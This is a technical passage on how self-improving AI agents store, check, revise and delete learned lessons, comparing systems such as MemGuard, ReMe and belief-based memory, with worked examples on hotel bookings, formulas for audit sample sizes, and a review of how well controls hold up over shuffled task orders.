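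The researchers checked 800 of the judge's verdicts and found 60 wrong passes and 64 wrong failures. The storage rules kept 38 of the 60 wrong passes out of active memory. The system later retrieved 18 of the remaining 22, 12 of those influenced an action, and 6 were linked to a failed task.

A version of MemGuard that used the judge only to decide what to store shows how much strict storage contributes on its own. On WebArena, this filter alone provided more than 70% of MemGuard's gain over ReasoningBank with three of the four models, but only 19% with the fourth. On command-line tasks, the filter added little, and most of the gain came from later controls.

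A developer can also compare several attempts at the same task. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ReMe that attempts each training task eight times. A model then compares the best attempt with the worst and writes down what made the difference. In one case, the system looked up a user's latest order and showed its details in the better attempt, but only listed order numbers in the worse one. This comparison gives the model more information than a single failure would, but the training tasks take eight times as much computation.

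After training, ReMe stores lessons from successful runs only. When a run fails, the model writes a lesson and the agent tries again, up to three times. The system keeps the lesson only if a retry succeeds. This test of the lesson's explanation is easy to run but weak. If the agent would succeed on 30% of retries anyway, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three retries (1 − 0.7³), even if the lessons are useless. The test also can't be used for tasks like the Lisbon booking, where each attempt could reserve another room.

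On 150 tool-use tasks, a small model succeeded 40.3% of the time without memory and 40.8% when ReMe stored lessons from every new run. Storing only lessons from successes raised the success rate to 44.3%, and adding retries raised it to 45.0%.

The model writing the lessons should also be allowed to write none. ReMe instructs the model to write one to three lessons from each run, and some other systems forbid an empty list, so the model has to find a lesson even in a run that succeeded only by luck. MemGuard's instructions set a maximum of three and let the model reject a candidate lesson. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) has separate criteria for scoring a decision to do nothing, so a model in training can be rewarded for it. The best evidence for allowing no lessons is indirect, because Nakayashiki's neutral instruction, which reduced harmful lessons, combined this option with other changes.

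### What to keep with a lesson

A lesson stored only as a sentence of advice is hard to check later. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, argue that each lesson needs a link to the run and outcome it came from. A developer can then find out why a model wrote the lesson and whether the same failure still occurs. When no label is available, their system infers the outcome from the agent's own reflections, and a success inferred this way deserves less trust than one confirmed by a program.

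A useful record of the Lisbon lesson might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Open the cancellation terms before confirming a rate |
| Use when | The user asks for free cancellation |
| Evidence | Step 6: the agent chose a rate marked "non-refundable" |
| Source of verdict | Reservation record, checked by a person |
| History | Link to the run, its date, and the lessons the agent had in its prompt |

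The last field lets a developer who deletes a bad lesson find later lessons that came from runs influenced by it.

ReMe checks each lesson before storing it. A judge scores the lesson from 0 to 1 on whether it is actionable, accurate, relevant, clear and new, and marks it invalid if it scores below 0.3 or has a fundamental problem. The judge sees only the lesson and its condition of use, not the run, so it can't tell whether the lesson matches what happened, though it can recognise vague advice. A lesson such as "Filter by price, take the cheapest rate and confirm" is specific and clear, so it would probably pass. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may miss subtler problems, and their component tests don't measure what this step adds.

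A better check would show the judge the run and require it to find the evidence for the lesson there. Using a stronger model to write the lessons also helps. When Cao and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter writer with a 32-billion-parameter one but kept the same small agent, the agent's success rate rose from 44.5% to 47.8%.

### Whether the lesson fits the present task

Even a lesson from a real success can fail if its assumptions no longer hold. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 134 simulated household tasks in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*. They gave the agent records of ten similar tasks, drawn from 252 successful runs. Those runs used an older command format, and some of their commands no longer worked.

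| What the agent received | Length (tokens) | Success, 14B model | Success, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved memory | – | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Old runs, unchanged | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Old runs, shortened | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Old runs, commands updated | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Shortened and restructured, commands updated | 1,617 | 81.3% | 93.3% |

The successful runs made the smaller model fail most of the tasks. Shortening them barely helped it, but rewriting 19 of the 877 lines in the current format restored its performance. Length mattered more for the larger model. Runs originally recorded in the current format helped the smaller model without any changes, raising its success rate from 72.4% to 79.9%.

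The rewriting used a fixed list of old commands and their replacements, so it needed no extra model calls. Someone has to know both formats to write the list, and any command not on it stays unchanged. Restructuring can also remove useful context. On travel planning, the larger model met all requirements in 11.3% of cases with full old runs and 6.4% with the adapted version.

A program can compare a stored command or field name with the current tool definition before the agent sees the lesson. In the earlier calendar example, this would catch the change from "attendees" to "guests". It wouldn't catch a change in meaning, such as a "Flexible" rate that no longer allows refunds, so the agent has to read the current terms. MemGuard instructs the agent to check that a lesson's condition applies and to ignore the lesson if it contradicts what the agent observes.

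Ranking lessons by similarity alone can't make these distinctions. When Wang and colleagues removed the judge's scores and the conflict penalties from MemGuard's ranking, one model's WebArena success rate fell from 58.4% to 50.1%, slightly below its rate with ReasoningBank. ReMe has a model reorder the retrieved lessons and rewrite them for the current task. In a test, these two steps raised success from 27.2% to 29.0%. ReMe as a whole added 2.5 seconds to tasks that took 21.4 seconds without memory.

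### Revising confidence after use

Results from later uses of a lesson provide evidence that the model didn't have when it wrote the lesson. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents the chance that a lesson helps with the current task as a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), with a mean of α / (α + β). A lesson with no evidence has the distribution Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5. With ordinary counting, each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, so one success gives Beta(2, 1) and 97 successes in 100 uses give Beta(98, 4). The second distribution is much narrower, which lets the system distinguish a lesson that has worked many times from one that may have worked once by luck.

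In this system, a small trained model predicts α and β from the task and the lesson, so a lesson's value can vary by task. The system chooses lessons by drawing a random number from each distribution and combining it with similarity, so it occasionally chooses lessons with little evidence.

After the task, the system reruns it once without each lesson it used. Let R be 1 if the agent succeeded with all the lessons and 0 if it failed, and let R₋ᵢ be the result without lesson i. The lesson's contribution is Aᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ. The new target for its value is

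yᵢ = λ(1 + Aᵢ)/2 + (1 − λ)(R + R̄ᵢ)/2

where R̄ᵢ is the average result of the reruns that kept lesson i, and λ sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose an agent has to book a refundable room in Porto and uses three lessons, one of which is "take the cheapest rate". The current belief about that lesson is Beta(3, 2), which has a mean of 0.6, and λ is 0.5. With all three lessons, the agent books a non-refundable room, so R = 0. Without the cheapest-rate lesson it succeeds, so A = 0 − 1 = −1. In the other two reruns the agent keeps that lesson and fails, so R̄ = 0. The target is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.

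Training mainly reduces the squared gap between the target and the mean, here (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36, so it moves the mean from 0.6 towards 0. One update moves it only part of the way. Because the update changes the small model's weights, it can also change the values of similar lessons.

The method averaged 53.4% across five sets of questions with one model, compared with 48.2% without memory and 49.5% for the best competing system. With another model, it averaged 54.6%, compared with 48.6% without memory and 52.1% for the best competing system. Part of the gain came from generating three answers and having a judge pick one. The reruns also take a lot of computation, since using three lessons means three extra attempts at each task.

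### When the later results are judged wrongly

Xu and colleagues scored every result against a known correct answer. An agent booking hotels would usually have only a judge.

If that judge overlooks cancellation terms, it passes all four Porto runs. Then R = 1, A = 0 and R̄ = 1, and the target is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The update now raises the bad lesson's value from 0.6 towards 0.75. Using the lesson more won't correct its value, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

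A judge's errors do less damage if they don't depend on the lesson being tested. They shrink the lesson's measured effect, just as they shrink a measured difference between two agents. The system would need more runs to detect a harmful lesson, but the measured effect would still be in the right direction.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of scattered errors by randomly corrupting their judge's labels. With one model on WebArena, corrupting 30% of the labels lowered MemGuard's success rate from 58.4% to 52.1%. The version that only filtered lessons fell from 52.0% to 43.5%, slightly below the 44.2% achieved with no memory. Keeping the judge's scores with each lesson and using them later therefore limited the damage. The researchers warn that this doesn't guarantee protection against systematic errors.

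### Deleting lessons by measured usefulness

ReMe deletes a lesson after at least five retrievals if no more than half of the tasks that used it succeeded. *RefCon* (2026) uses the same type of rule. The rule's weakness is its fixed threshold. On tasks with simulated everyday apps, ReMe's smallest agent succeeded about 25% of the time. At that rate, a lesson with no effect would have a 90% chance of being deleted at its fifth retrieval, and even a lesson that doubled the success rate to 50% would have a 50% chance. A fairer rule would compare results on tasks that used the lesson with results on similar tasks that didn't.

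In the component test, deleting stored lessons raised ReMe's average success rate by only 0.17 points, but it raised the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts from 64.7% to 68.0%.

*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) uses simulations to test a similar score, the success rate on tasks where the system retrieved a given memory. When the system retrieved memories at random, the score ranked them almost correctly after 10,000 tasks, with a 0.89 correlation to their true usefulness. But when the system retrieved especially useful memories only on hard tasks, the correlation fell to −0.33, so deleting the lowest-scoring memories would have removed some of the best. Comparing results only among hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14.

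The score also failed when the system always retrieved a useful memory and a useless one together, since both got the same score. Their scores began to differ only when the useful one appeared alone in about 30% of tasks. The method did better with an outdated fact, whose score fell from 0.97 to about 0.40 within a few hundred tasks of the fact becoming wrong, and eventually to 0.17.

One bad result is a poor reason to delete a lesson. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) found that even the label for a single memory-task pair could change with the measurement conditions. A safer first step is to stop retrieving a suspect lesson but keep it in an archive, as MemGuard does, so a person can review it and restore it if necessary.

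### Auditing the memory

None of these automatic controls can reliably find errors that the judge keeps making. A developer needs people to check a random sample of lessons against the original runs and, where possible, against outside evidence such as reservation records.

Suppose people check 200 lessons that the system stored as successes and find that 160 are right. The estimated share of right lessons is p = 160/200 = 80%, and its 95% margin of error is

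1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 5.5 points

The true share is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. If the developer had required at least 75%, this audit wouldn't quite establish it.

To choose the sample size in advance, the developer can rearrange the formula, where d is the desired margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

| Margin (points either way) | Lessons to check if about 80% are right | If the share is unknown (p = 50%) |
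|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62 | 97 |
| 5 | 246 | 385 |
| 3 | 683 | 1,068 |

A small memory needs fewer checks. If a very large memory would need n checks, a memory of N lessons needs n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), so a memory of 500 needs about 165 instead of 246. The formulas assume that lessons are independent, but lessons from the same run will often be wrong together. Sampling one lesson per run avoids this, although the result then describes runs rather than all the lessons.

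The average can hide a high error rate on one topic. If 20 of the 200 lessons were about bookings and only 5 of those were right, 86% of the other 180 would be right. The developer should then review every booking lesson and fix the judge before it adds more. The developer should also check frequently retrieved lessons separately, because a mistake in one affects more tasks.

Auditing a sample finds only some of the wrong lessons. If a random sample of 200 lessons from a memory of 1,000 contained 40 wrong ones, deleting those would leave about 160 other wrong lessons in the memory. If each check took 27 minutes, as long as experts in the Who&When study took to label a failure, the 200 checks would take 90 hours.

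### Which controls hold up over long task streams

Ye and colleagues found that shuffling the tasks could turn the small gain from memory into a loss, so a single run is weak evidence. Most of the controls in this section have not been tested with the tasks shuffled.

| Control | Tasks | Repeated runs | Shuffled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMe's storage and deletion rules | 150 tool-use tasks | Three | None reported |
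| MemGuard, main tests | Four benchmarks | Five | None reported |
| MemGuard, long test | 2,294 coding issues | Two | None, in date order |
| Revised beliefs | Five sets of questions | None reported | None, fixed order |
| Updated commands | 134 household tasks with a fixed memory | One | Not applicable |
| Success counts | Up to 10,000 simulated tasks | 20 | Random simulated tasks |

MemGuard's long test is the best evidence that a control on stored lessons can keep working as real tasks accumulate. MemGuard led ReasoningBank by an average of 3.0 points, and its lead grew from zero in the first fifth of the issues to 5.9 points in the last fifth.

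Some studies have tested complete memory systems on tasks in shuffled order, but they don't isolate the effect of any single control. *EASE* (2026) used six orders of the same 120 household tasks. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) used four orders of 600 tasks, with success rates from 57.5% to 63.8%. The 95% interval for the average starts at 56.4%, barely above the 56.2% that a simpler agent scored in the original order.

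The order of episodes can also change which method appears best. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), three methods learned from the same five episodes in three different orders, and a different method ranked first each time.

Before attributing a small gain to a control, a developer should run the same memory twice without changing anything. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) used the difference between two such runs to show the smallest improvement its test could detect.

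Testing several orders is expensive because, as *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) points out, the memory has to be rebuilt for each one. Comparing an agent with and without one control takes 18 runs if each version is run three times in each of three orders. On WebArena, that would cost about $450 at the price Ye and colleagues paid per run, plus the cost of judging the runs and writing the lessons.
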